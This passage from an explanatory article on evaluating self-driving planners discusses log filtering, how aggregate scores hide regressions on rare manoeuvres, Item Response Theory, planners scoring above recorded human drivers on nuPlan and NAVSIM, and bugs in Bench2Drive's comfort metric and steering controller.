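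The new process therefore requires each 30-second segment to have at least one message and no gap longer than 1 second in each of the four kinds of data that the braking test needs. In a larger collection from one type of car, 74% of the recorded hours were usable.

Runs that crash are at least easy to notice. An emergency braking system that does not activate because it receives no speed signal would be more misleading, because the segment would count as driving without a false activation and make the result look more precise than it is. Leaving out the bad segments can also bias the result. If recorders fail more often in heat or on rough roads, the remaining logs will underrepresent those conditions.

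### What one overall score hides

A single score for a very large log set mostly measures performance in the most common kinds of driving. Suppose 97,000 of 100,000 segments are lane-following, 3,000 are left turns across oncoming traffic, and a new version changes the failures as follows.

| Kind of driving | Segments | Old version's failures | New version's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-following | 97,000 | 970 | 776 |
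| Left turns | 3,000 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,030 | 926 |

Total failures can fall by 10% while the failure rate on left turns rises from 2% to 5%. KE:SAI warns more generally that gains in an average can hide weak individual skills, and that the ranking of policies can depend on the mix of tasks in the benchmark.

Scoring each kind of driving separately exposes the problem but produces false alarms. If engineers divide the set into 200 categories and count a change as real when it has less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about ten categories will seem to have changed when nothing has. They can require stronger evidence for each category, or recheck the categories that seem to have changed on logs they did not use in the first comparison.

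KE:SAI is exploring Item Response Theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. In its simplest form, the probability that a policy with ability $\theta$ passes a segment of difficulty $b$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A policy whose ability equals the segment's difficulty passes half the time, and one whose ability is 1 higher passes 73% of the time. The method estimates ability and difficulty from the results, so passing a hard segment counts as stronger evidence of ability than passing one that every policy passes. A single ability score would still hide the left turns in the example, so each skill would need its own estimate.

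By 2026, some planners scored higher than the recorded human drivers. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes DriveRL, a planner that receives exact object positions and learned by driving in simulations made from nuPlan logs. On a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, DriveRL scored 95.2 with replayed traffic and 94.3 with reactive traffic, while the recorded drives scored 93.5 and 80.3. *TerraZero* (2026) reports a similar score of 94.2 in reactive traffic for a planner trained entirely by driving among copies of itself.

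These scores don't mean that the planners drive better than people. The large difference in reactive traffic arises mostly because the recorded human can't respond to the simulated cars. The human's score also depends on the set-up. *TerraZero* gives the recorded drives 82.1 on the same scenarios where *DriveZero* gives them 80.3, probably because different controllers steered the car along the recorded path. DriveRL also trained partly among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that controls traffic in nuPlan's reactive test. *DriveZero* notes that training among more natural drivers brought little benefit on nuPlan because the benchmark doesn't reward it.

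On NAVSIM, DriveZero, the camera-only planner that learned from DriveRL, has the same total score as the human driver, but equal totals can hide differences between the two.

| Driver | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero with extra simulated training scenes | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

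In the overall score, DriveZero's greater progress along the route makes up for its more frequent collisions and smaller safety margins. Its collision score of 99.0 means that it caused a collision in at least 1% of the 4-second scenes, or at least one in every seven minutes of such driving. The rate on the road would be much lower, because the scenes are harder than average and the traffic can't react. Even so, a human driver with that record would not be considered equal to one with no collisions.

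Errors in the scoring program can also make a score wrong. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) examined the comfort score in the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive. The score copies nuPlan's limits on acceleration and turning, but the program assumes 10 measurements a second when CARLA records 20, and compares degrees with limits in radians. As a result, most normal driving counts as uncomfortable. The program also scores each second separately, so a stuck car counts as comfortable for every second it stands still. Across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. After the researchers corrected the errors and scored comfort by distance instead of time, the correlation was 0.06.

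Bench2Drive's standard controller often replaces the model's steering with its own steering towards the next point on the route. In a test on ten routes, switching this off lowered UniAD's driving score from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A baseline that ignores its cameras, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the route scored 48.6 with the standard set-up. Ten routes are too few for precise scores, but UniAD's drop is too large to dismiss. The controller had been hiding steering errors that a closed-loop test is meant to expose.

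A log-replay test can contain the same kinds of error as Bench2Drive, which doesn't use recorded drives. An engineer can look for them by running simple baselines through the same scoring program: a car that never moves, one that holds a constant speed, and the recorded drive itself. If the stationary car gets the best comfort score, or the constant-speed car scores almost as well as a policy with cameras, the scoring needs fixing before anyone uses it to compare software versions.
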